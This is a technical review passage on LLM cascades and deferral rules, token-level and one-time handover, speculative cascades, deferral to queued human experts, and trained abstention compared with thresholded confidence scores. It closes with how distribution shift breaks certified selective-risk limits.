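A cascade runs a small model on every question and a large one only on the questions it defers. If the small model costs c₁ per question, the large one costs c₂, and the cascade defers a share D of the questions, the average cost per question is c₁ + D·c₂. When c₁ is a tenth of c₂, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model if it defers fewer than 90% of the questions.

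The best rule compares the two models' chances of being right, but the system has to decide before it runs the large model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict from the small model's token probabilities whether deferring would help:

1. Run both models on training questions with known answers.
2. Label a question 1 if only the large model gets it right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Describe each of the small model's answers by several quantiles of its token log-probabilities, their sum and their average.
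4. Train the network to predict the label from these numbers.

Step 3 gives the network the same number of inputs however long the answer is. Feeding it the raw token probabilities, padded with zeros to a fixed length, often worked poorly.

The table shows how much each rule improved on deferring at random, averaged over all deferral rates, when FLAN-T5 Base deferred to FLAN-T5 Large.

| Task | Sum | Best of three fixed quantiles | Learned rule | Learned rule with hidden states |
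|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +4.8% | +15.5% | +19.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | −2.6% | +7.3% | +10.4% | +12.2% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | +7.1% | +5.2% | +5.0% |
| Translation from French | +2.8% | +2.8% | +3.0% | +2.9% |

The learned rule was the most consistent across 17 data sets, although the plain sum beat it in Swahili. The version with hidden states also reads the first layer of the large model, so the system has to start running that model on every question. The improvements are relative, so the 15.5% on trivia meant an average accuracy of 9.7% instead of 8.4%. The absolute difference is small because both models, now obsolete, got most questions wrong.

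The label in step 2 doesn't account for the harm of deferring when only the small model is right. Suppose the large model alone is right on 30% of the questions in one group and the small model alone on 25%, while in another group the figures are 20% and 0%. A network that predicts the label well will defer the first group first, although deferring raises accuracy by only 5 percentage points there, compared with 20 in the second group. For translation, Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the difference between the two models' quality scores.

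Some newer cascades have a risk guarantee. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method by Jung and colleagues (2025) that uses a binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing to limit the small model's selective risk. This doesn't limit the error rate of the whole system. If the small model answers 60% of the questions and gets 10% of those wrong, and the large model gets 25% of the rest wrong, the system gets 16% of all questions wrong. Jung and colleagues also extend the guarantee to the whole cascade, in which the last model can abstain.

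Wu and colleagues have the large model write a strategy for solving similar problems when it answers a deferred question. Their system then adds the most relevant strategies to the small model's later prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the small model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the large one, this cut calls to the large model by up to 48%. Three of the four main test sets contain many variations on the same problems, which favours the method.

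The strategies also change the small model's answers after calibration. Wu and colleagues keep the old threshold and prove that the guaranteed risk falls, but they assume that at least as many answers pass the threshold and that fewer of them are wrong. Checking these assumptions would require recalibrating with the strategies in place.

*Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) describes most existing cascades as heuristic. It treats each model as a box that costs money to open, so the system has to decide whether to pay for another answer and which answer to deliver. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) routes queries based on the weak model's responses and needs no labelled data, but certifying an error rate would require some labels.

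The large model can also correct the small model's output instead of generating its own. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes translation systems that estimate the quality of each segment of a small model's translation and have a large language model correct only the segments rated poor.

### Handing over the rest of an answer

*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) extends the deferral loss to parts of a text. In one-time deferral, the rejector picks a position j, the small model writes the tokens before it, and the expert writes the rest. The expert writes the whole text if j = 1, and the small model does if j = L + 1, where L is the maximum length.

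Each position has a cost kⱼ, made up of the loss on the finished text and a charge for the expert's work. The deferral loss is the cost of the chosen position. As for classifiers, Rayan and Tewari minimise a surrogate instead. Their network turns the prompt into shares qⱼ, one for each permitted position, which add up to 1. With cross-entropy, the surrogate loss for one example is

−Σ (k_max − kⱼ) · log qⱼ, summed over the permitted positions,

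where k_max is the highest of the costs. Suppose the expert may take over at token 1, at token 11 or not at all, with costs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The weights are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the loss is smallest when the shares are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The rejector picks token 11, which has the lowest cost.

Rayan and Tewari prove that this surrogate is consistent for a fixed small model if the costs are bounded and at least two positions have different costs. If every position had the same cost, all the weights would be zero and there would be nothing to learn.

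This loss treats every token position as a separate expert, so it has the same problem as deferral with many experts. Handing over at token 11 or token 12 gives nearly the same text, but the network has to learn which is slightly better. In the experiments, allowing handovers only at more widely spaced positions worked better than allowing them at every position.

The rejector also chooses the position from the prompt alone, before the small model has written anything, so a mistake in the text can't trigger a handover. The stopping rules in the previous section, by contrast, use the prefix.

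One-time deferral suits experts that can complete a sequence but can't supply one token at a time. Rayan and Tewari tested it on finding a short route through 50 cities, where a neural network chose the first stops and an optimisation program completed the route. They measured how much longer these routes were than those the program produced alone, averaged over deferral rates. One-time deferral reduced this excess by 11.5% compared with random deferral, while the best rule for deferring whole routes reduced it by 6.2%.

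### Handing over single tokens

In token-level deferral, the rejector decides again before every token. It sees the prompt and the prefix, which may contain tokens from both the small model and the expert. For one position, let ℓ be the loss on the small model's next token and c the cost of using the expert's token, including the expert's errors. The rejector computes a score s and defers if s is at least 0, so the loss is c if it defers and ℓ if it doesn't. The loss for a text is the average over its positions. With the logistic function, the surrogate loss at each position is

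ℓ · log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + c · log(1 + eˢ).

Suppose the small model's loss after a certain prefix averages 0.4 and the expert's cost averages 0.2. The surrogate is then smallest at s = ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, so the system defers. The surrogate is consistent because the best score is always the logarithm of the ratio of these two averages, which is positive exactly when the small model's average loss is higher than the expert's average cost.

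Rayan and Tewari's theorem assumes a fixed small model and an expert cost that never falls below some positive minimum. In their summarisation experiment, the expert cost was zero whenever the expert's token appeared in the reference summary, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover that experiment. Adding a small cost for each call to the expert would fix this.

The experiment used XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. A small model, T5-small, deferred to a larger one, T5-base. Summaries could have at most 20 tokens. The quality measure, ROUGE-1, counts the words that a summary has in common with a reference summary. The table gives the reduction in loss compared with random deferral, averaged over all fractions of deferred tokens.

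| What the expert writes | Rule | Improvement | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | learned | 7.6% | 0.9 |
| Single tokens | threshold on token probability | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| The rest of the summary | learned | 2.4% | 4.0 |
| The rest of the summary | start at the least probable token | −1.5% | 2.1 |
| The whole summary | best of seven rules | 0.4% | 3.5 |

Only the token-level gains are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Deferring single tokens accounts for most of the gain, since a plain threshold already achieves 5.5%. The test was small, with 100 articles per run and models that are tiny by today's standards. The near-zero result for whole summaries may be specific to this task, because Gupta and colleagues found whole-answer rules that beat random deferral on most of their tasks.

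The comparison counts deferred tokens, not computing time, and calling a large model for one token at a time is slow. *TokenRouter* (2026), a system for running such methods efficiently, covers five of them. In three, CITER, R2R and Co-LLM, the large model returns control after one token. In R-Stitch, the large model keeps generating until it is confident about the next token, so one handover can cover many tokens.

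### Letting the large model check a draft

Speculative decoding reduces the number of calls to the large model. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model scores them in one parallel pass. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the system keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

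Here is how this works for the first word of the sore-throat diagnosis, with made-up probabilities for the large model.

| First word | Small model (q) | Large model (p) | Drafted and kept | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Glandular | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Infectious | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Speculative decoding produces each token with the same probability as the large model would. It therefore saves time without changing output quality, but it can't do better than the large model, even on tokens where the small one is more accurate.

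*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) combines this check with a deferral rule that selects which model's probabilities to follow at each token. The drafted token stays if the rule selects the small model, but has to pass the check if it selects the large one.

The large model has scored the draft anyway, so the rule can compare the two models' confidence. It defers if the small model's highest token probability is below the large model's highest minus a penalty α. To use this rule, an ordinary token-level cascade would have to run the large model before every token, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Rayan and Tewari avoid the extra calls by training the rejector to predict the expert's cost.

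Another version of the rule replaces α with α·D, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. D is also the chance that the check rejects a drafted token, so the penalty for deferring is larger where deferring would waste more of the draft. In the example, D is 0.3. The system defers when α = 0.2, because 0.5 is below 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54, but keeps the small model's word when α = 0.5, because 0.5 is above 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

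Narasimhan and colleagues tested speculative cascades with T5 and Gemma models on tasks such as translation, summarisation and coding. They report better trade-offs between speed and quality than with ordinary cascades or speculative decoding. The rule uses each model's probabilities as estimates of its accuracy, so if the large model is overconfident, the system will defer too often. The expert must also be able to score a draft in parallel, so it cannot be a person.

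### The best token may not be best for the text

The consistency theorem for token-level deferral concerns the average loss per token given the prefix. Narasimhan and colleagues also treat the prefix as fixed when they derive the best rule for token-level cascades, but they point out that one could optimise all positions together. The distinction matters because each deferral decision changes later prefixes.

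Suppose a small model is writing a ten-token diagnosis and can call an expert model. If the first token is right, the small model gets the other nine right. If the first token is wrong, the other nine are wrong too, whichever model writes them. The first token is right with probability 0.5 if the small model chooses it and 0.6 if the expert does. Calling the expert adds a penalty of 0.15 token errors.

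| Who writes the first word | Expected cost of the first token | Expected cost of the text | Chance of a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50% |
| Expert | 0.55 | 4.15 | 60% |

A rejector that minimises the loss at each token will keep the small model's first token, although deferring would produce a better text. More training data won't change this, because keeping the first token already minimises the loss at that token.

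The token loss may also be a poor measure of meaning. In the summarisation experiment, a token counted as right if it appeared anywhere in the reference summary. If the reference is "The company sued the minister", then "The minister sued the company" has no token errors.

Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Handoff Curves*, faced a similar problem in tasks with many steps. The TwinRouterBench benchmark labels each step with the cheapest level of model, from 0 to 3, that is good enough for it. Matos and colleagues replaced each label with the highest level that the current step or any later step needs. If the remaining steps need levels 1, 3 and 1, the first one's new label is 3. Training on the new labels raised the benchmark's pass score by 7.8 percentage points and the cost savings by 6.3 points. Part of this gain comes from how the benchmark is scored, because it fails any run that switches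 permanently to a cheaper model before a step that needs level 3.

### Each threshold produces different texts

If the system defers only whole answers, each calibration question has two possible answers, one from each model. People can grade both once and use those grades to calculate the error rate at any threshold.

This shortcut doesn't work when handovers happen within a text. Suppose the small model's most probable first word is "Viral", at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.45 on the token probability, the system keeps the word and writes "Viral pharyngitis". With a threshold of 0.55, the large model replaces it with "Glandular", and the small model continues with "fever". The second diagnosis has to be marked separately, because its mark can't be inferred from the first.

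Calibration therefore requires running the whole system again at every candidate threshold and having someone mark every new text. After that, Learn then Test can compare the thresholds as before. Rayan and Tewari compare rejectors over the whole range of thresholds but don't certify an error rate for any of them.

With 500 questions and ten thresholds, calibration can require 5,000 texts. Fixed-sequence testing can reduce this number, because the system only has to run until the first threshold fails. With a target risk of 10% and δ = 5%, a threshold passes if at most 38 of its 500 texts are wrong. If no threshold passes, deferral alone can't meet the target, and the system must also abstain on some questions.

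Matos and colleagues carried out every handover they wanted to measure, in 34,204 complete runs, instead of relying on records of past runs. They did so because a study they cite found that inserting another model's logged outputs into a run doesn't reproduce what happens when that model takes over.

### Handing over a task in progress

Those runs used three Qwen models on tool use, customer service and booking dialogues. For each task, Matos and colleagues measured success and cost when a second model took over permanently after different numbers of steps. They then compared choosing a model only at the start with also allowing a later handover. In their main comparison, which started with a 35-billion-parameter model, the later handover had no established benefit in tool use or booking dialogues, and it raised costs in tool use over a range of settings.

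The study had only two runs for each handover, so it could have missed a small benefit. The rule also assigned no value to waiting for more information.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) defers single actions of an agent, a language model that carries out a task step by step. In ALFWorld the agent does household chores in a simulated home, and in MiniGrid it has to find a key and open a door. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action, and the system averages −log p over the action's tokens. If the average is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action. Scoring the action predicted mistakes better than scoring the reasoning did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.62.

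| System | Success in ALFWorld | Cost of 400 ALFWorld tasks | Success in MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3 80B, random deferral to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, deferral to GPT-5.2 by score | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of the steps to GPT-5.2 matched the performance of GPT-5.2 alone at about a third of the cost. Deferral scored 2.5 percentage points higher, but this difference could easily be chance, since the standard deviations are 1.1 and 1.9 points. Its lead over random deferral is also uncertain. In MiniGrid, deferral scored 4 points lower than GPT-5.2 alone.

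Deferring by score cost more than deferring at random because the calls to the large model came later, when the prompt already contained a long history. The small model became less confident as a failing run went on, and by the time it deferred, the large model may have had little chance to correct the run.

Piatrashyn and colleagues ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and used the results to choose a threshold that would produce an average of five calls to the large model per task. But once the large model has acted, the small model faces different situations and its scores change, so the number of calls drifts from the target. The team found that the drift was slight and suggests setting the threshold with deferral switched on. Guaranteeing a limit on failures would also require setting it this way, with separate runs for each candidate threshold.

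### Experts with a waiting list

Unlike a large model, a doctor can't answer many questions at once. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study systems in which deferred questions wait in a queue. In their main simulations, one question arrives per round, and the experts complete a waiting question in 35% of rounds. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer from the model, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

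The best policy defers if the model's accuracy at the given confidence level is below

1 − M/cₑ,

where cₑ is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of adding a question to the queue, including the delays it causes. By their formulas, the cut-off in the last round is 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four questions are waiting and 9% if seven are. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would therefore go to a doctor when the queue is empty and straight to the patient when four others are waiting. This minimises the total cost, but it doesn't keep the selective risk below a fixed limit, because the system releases less reliable answers as the queue grows.

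The system has to estimate the model's accuracy during use, and it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews the question. If a few unlucky reviews make a confidence level look more accurate than it is, the system may stop deferring answers at that level and never get the reviews that would correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low will be corrected, because those answers are still sent for review. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence limit on the accuracy, which makes the system defer more while it has few reviews.

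The benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the accuracies from the start. For K confidence levels and T rounds, the expected extra cost over this benchmark grows no faster than √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors, so the extra cost per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof assumes that confidence levels and correctness are i.i.d. over time.

In one set of tests, small Qwen models answered each question 20 times, with self-consistency as the confidence score. On medical exam questions, Qwen3 4B was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best learning algorithm on the same questions. The experts in these tests were simulated and always right.

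### Few tests with people

Tests in which people take over a text are very rare. Gupta et al., Narasimhan et al. and Piatrashyn et al. all use a larger model as the expert, and Rayan and Tewari use a larger model and an optimisation program. *L2D-Clinical* (2026), which studies the classification of clinical texts, uses GPT-5 as the expert. A language model also supplied labels for that study, and human experts validated only 5%. Piatrashyn et al. cite an exception from 2023, in which robots ask a person for help when uncertain, but the person decides on an action rather than continuing a text.

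Results from deferring to models may not carry over to deferring to people, such as doctors. No doctor would supply one word at a time, which rules out token-level deferral. One-time deferral is possible, but a doctor who takes over halfway has to read the patient's question and the draft first. Finishing the last 50 tokens could then take as long as writing a new answer, so a charge for each deferred token would underestimate the cost. The doctor might also accept a wrong diagnosis at the start of the draft that they would not have made themselves.

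Measuring these effects at three handover points for 500 questions would require doctors to write 1,500 completions. Each question would also need three different doctors, so that no doctor sees the same question twice.

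## Is it better to threshold a score or to train the model to say it does not know?

A system can defer only if someone is available to take the case. Otherwise it has to abstain. Most of the methods so far do this with an outside rule that withholds low-scoring answers. The alternative is to train the model to write "I don't know" itself, with no separate score or threshold. On current evidence, the outside rule does at least as well if the developer first trains the model to answer accurately. The rule is also much easier to adjust.

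### A test that makes guessing unprofitable

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), only one gives any credit for abstaining. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to favour models that guess.

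The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points when t is 0.9.

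In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also write the rule with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting these scores from 1 gives costs of 0, 1 − t and 1, which are the costs in Chow's rule with an abstention penalty c = 1 − t. Under that rule, the model also answers if p > 1 − c = t. The test therefore rewards a model for applying Chow's rule to its own answers.

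The earlier table of ten medical questions shows how the penalty changes the best policy.

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Answer if the score is above 0.60 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer if the score is above 0.85 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

### Results on abstention benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt stated the reward for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but not often enough. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

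Kalai and colleagues also had each model write two answers and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so it would lower a model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same check improved the score at every penalty.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 (a target of 80%) to commercial products that search documents before they answer. The products aren't told the penalty, so the test measures their default behavior. A low score could mean that a product estimates its confidence poorly, or only that its developer had a lower target in mind.

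GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. According to the website Live in the Future, this was a record, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. This rate is apparently the share of questions answered wrongly, rather than abstained on, among those the model didn't get right, since it is too high to be a share of all questions. If so, the model abstained on only about 5% of all questions, and its selective risk was about 40%.

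AbstentionBench (2025) includes questions with false premises or missing information. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several large evaluations in which even leading models abstained unreliably. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

### Two ways to train abstention

Developers can teach a model to say it does not know by fine-tuning it on examples of when to abstain. They grade the model's answers to training questions and treat the questions it got wrong as beyond its knowledge. Some methods then train the model to reply "I don't know" to those questions. R-Tuning, from 2024, instead trains it to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and evaluators count "I am unsure" as abstaining. These labels describe the model before fine-tuning,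 so they can become outdated as the model changes.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for each question, and those with above-average rewards become more probable. Suppose five outputs include one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is −0.4, so the abstention's reward of 0 is above average and abstaining becomes more probable. With three right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.4, so abstaining becomes less probable.

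If abstaining earns r instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above (1 + r)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce models that answer above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models on three question sets in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. For example, Qwen3 8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions on TriviaQA. In the ninth combination, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher.

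They also found that raising the reward from −1 to −0.9 made coverage drop abruptly, while further increases had little effect. One likely reason is that when all five outputs abstain, they earn the same reward, so the model gets no signal to start answering that question again. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis with a similar explanation, that training signals vanish.

### Comparing one point with a curve

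OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But a model that answers nothing makes no errors, so an error rate means little unless coverage is reported with it.

The two routes are hard to compare because moving a threshold traces out the whole risk-coverage curve, while a model trained to abstain usually gives a single point. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second gives far more right answers but also far more wrong ones. It might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

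Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches by their error rates at matched coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 600 of 1,000 questions, they compare its error rate with that of the 600 highest-scoring answers from the system that thresholds a score. Their October 2026 study used Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the factual question sets Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The thresholding rules used semantic entropy or a probe on the hidden states. Zhang and colleagues applied both to the original models and to versions trained only to answer correctly, with no reward for abstaining.

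The table gives selective risk averaged over the nine combinations. Each column uses the coverage of one trained abstainer. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method designed to prevent the collapse in coverage.

| System | R-Tuning's coverage | TruthRL's coverage | UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 43% | 56% | 41% |
| The trained abstainer | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
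| Original model, probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| Accuracy-trained model, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL beat that threshold by more than 4 percentage points, but it had no advantage over a threshold on a model trained for accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between reducing errors by withholding wrong answers and reducing them by correcting the answers. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and has to abstain on 400. If 300 of the withheld answers were wrong, 100 errors remain among the 600 answers it gives, a risk of 16.7%. If training also corrects 30 of those 100 errors, the risk falls to 11.7%, although the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

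The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained and 84.6% of those on which a semantic entropy threshold abstained, so the two methods were about equally good at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. TruthRL's advantage came from correcting wrong answers, which ordinary accuracy training also does. A comparison with a weaker score, the average token log-probability, would have hidden this, because the original model had wrongly answered only 59.5% of the questions that score rejected.

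The accuracy-trained models with a probe also beat TruthRL on average, but this result is much less certain. Across all three abstention rewards, they had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The gain came from Qwen3 8B, where their risk was 5 points lower. TruthRL was slightly better on the two older models.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination, but it often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially for Llama. Fitting a new probe to the trained model largely avoided this loss.

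### Evidence for training the decision

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training can improve the decision itself. They reward a model for correctly predicting, before it attempts a problem, whether it can solve the problem or should delegate it. On mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B reached macro-F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.85, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for a probe that also saw only the question. Scores taken from finished answers came closer to the trained models. In the earlier comparison of such scores, the best method, self-consistency, reached 0.78, and the trained 4B model reached 0.80. Training therefore seems most useful when the system has to decide before generating an answer.

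The training method also affects how well a model can still solve problems. After reinforcement learning, the models in this study solved about as many problems as before. After fine-tuning on only the labels "solve" and "delegate", they kept an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) studied both routes with Qwen3 14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and compared it with the model's calibrated estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. At confidence targets of 65% and 85%, the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. Answers were marked by exact match, but the result held when people reviewed some of the marks.

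The reinforcement-learning runs produced no consistent gains, but each used only 504 questions. The planned comparisons also tested reinforcement-learning variants against one another, not against the selector, so the study doesn't show which approach is better.

### The choice inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues asked in September 2026 why a model answers a question when its internal computations contain signs that it can't. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a document missing.

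Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's raw scores (logits) for the first token by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

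The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components. To find the components that matter, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each one and tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They added pressure first to open the gates and then to close them, and kept the components whose gates resisted this pressure, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

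The interventions only partly support this explanation. Strengthening the components labelled as promoting abstention made models abstain more, on both answerable and unanswerable questions. But removing the components labelled as promoting answers made models answer more often, the opposite of what one would expect from the label. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

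A small network given the selected components' contributions made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin. It also cut wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. An outside rule can therefore use information that the model contains but doesn't use. The study didn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which a limit on selective risk must also include.

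### Adding a guarantee

Training a model to abstain does not by itself guarantee a limit on its risk. The penalty makes answering worthwhile only when p is above t, but it doesn't make the model's estimate of p correct. If the estimates were exact, the selective risk would stay below 1 − t, as under Chow's rule. The negative scores on SimpleQA show that models can be far from meeting this bound.

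The simplest remedy is to test the finished model on fresh labelled questions. TruthRL's version of Qwen3 8B, trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining, answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions and got 15.4% of those wrong. At those rates, 1,000 questions would produce about 781 answers, 121 of them wrong. With only one rule to test, the binomial bound would show with 95% confidence that the true selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) is at most about 18%.

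A user who wants at most 10% errors needs a way to make the model answer fewer questions. The developer can fit a confidence score on separate data for the answers the model still gives, and treat each "I don't know" as scoring below every threshold. Every question then has one score and, if answered, one loss, so Learn then Test applies as before. By the earlier formula for minimum abstention, the developer in the example would have to withhold at least 6% of the remaining answers even with a perfect score, which would lower coverage to about 73%.

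Zhang and colleagues tried this combination on Qwen3 8B, fitting a probe to the answers TruthRL still gave, though they didn't certify an error rate. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model with a probe at low coverage but did worse at higher coverage. On TriviaQA the two were about equal. The combination can never answer more questions than the model trained to abstain, because there is no answer to release when that model writes "I don't know".

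If a model responds to a target stated in its prompt, the developer can also adjust coverage by changing that target. The developer could run the calibration questions with targets of 90%, 75% and 50%, have people mark the answers from each run, and test the targets in that order. Each target needs its own run because changing the prompt can change the answers.

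## What breaks the guarantees once a system is in use?

A certified limit on selective risk applies to later questions only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set and go through the same model, prompt, score and threshold. All of these can change once the system is in use.

### More hard questions

Suppose a hospital certifies a threshold for a target risk of 10%, using calibration questions of which one in five is hard. In winter, the share of hard questions doubles. The table gives results for 1,000 questions in each period.

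| Period | Easy questions answered | Wrong | Hard questions answered | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (800 easy, 200 hard) | 720 | 36 | 100 | 30 | 66/820 = 8% |
| Winter (600 easy, 400 hard) | 540 | 27 | 200 | 60 | 87/740 = 12% |

The system still answers 90% of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, with the same error rates of 5% and 30%. Only the mix of easy and hard questions has changed, but the risk is now above its limit. Coverage also fell from 82% to 74%, which the hospital can see without grading any answers.

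If the hospital knows the new mix of easy and hard questions, it can correct for the change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes an earlier method that weights each calibration example by how much more common its type has become. Here each easy question would count 0.75 times and each hard one twice, which reproduces the winter figures in advance. The method requires the relation between questions and right answers to stay the same. A new virus that causes familiar symptoms would violate this, because the same description would now call for a different diagnosis.

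### Unfamiliar text with a high score

Coverage does not reveal failures if the model is confident about inputs it handles badly. In an early study of this problem, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it other texts. For some CNN articles, its entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

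They first tried to recognise unfamiliar texts by perplexity, which ranks outputs in the same order as the average token log-probability. Its AUROC for telling unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones was 0.424, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model was if anything more confident on the unfamiliar articles. Perplexity did better on online forums and chat dialogues, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91.

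Their alternative averages the model's hidden states over a text to get one vector. The score is this vector's distance from those of the training texts minus its distance from those of general web text, so a high score means the text is unlike the training data. Applied to the summaries, this score reached 0.958 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. But in a similar translation test, none of the scores marked legal texts as unfamiliar, perhaps because those texts shared many words with the training data.

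An unfamiliar input can still get a good answer, so Ren and colleagues combined the distance with perplexity to decide which outputs to release. They report that the combination worked much better than perplexity alone on shifted inputs. The models they tested are long obsolete. Certifying an error rate on shifted inputs would also still require graded examples of them.

### Thresholds moved to new data

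Kotte tested newer models by choosing a threshold on one dataset and applying it to another, with a target risk of 10%. The last column excludes the two transfers that met the target.

| Calibration data | New data | Base risk on new data | Target missed | Selective risk when missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news | Names in social media | 40–53% | 5 of 6 | 19–67% |
| Names in news | Names in Wikipedia | 43–63% | 5 of 6 | 27–100% |
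| Trivia questions | Google queries | 75–84% | 4 of 4 | 39–56% |

Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system released almost nothing. Sometimes the threshold hardly reduced risk. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had a selective risk of 46% on social media, compared with a base risk of 50%.

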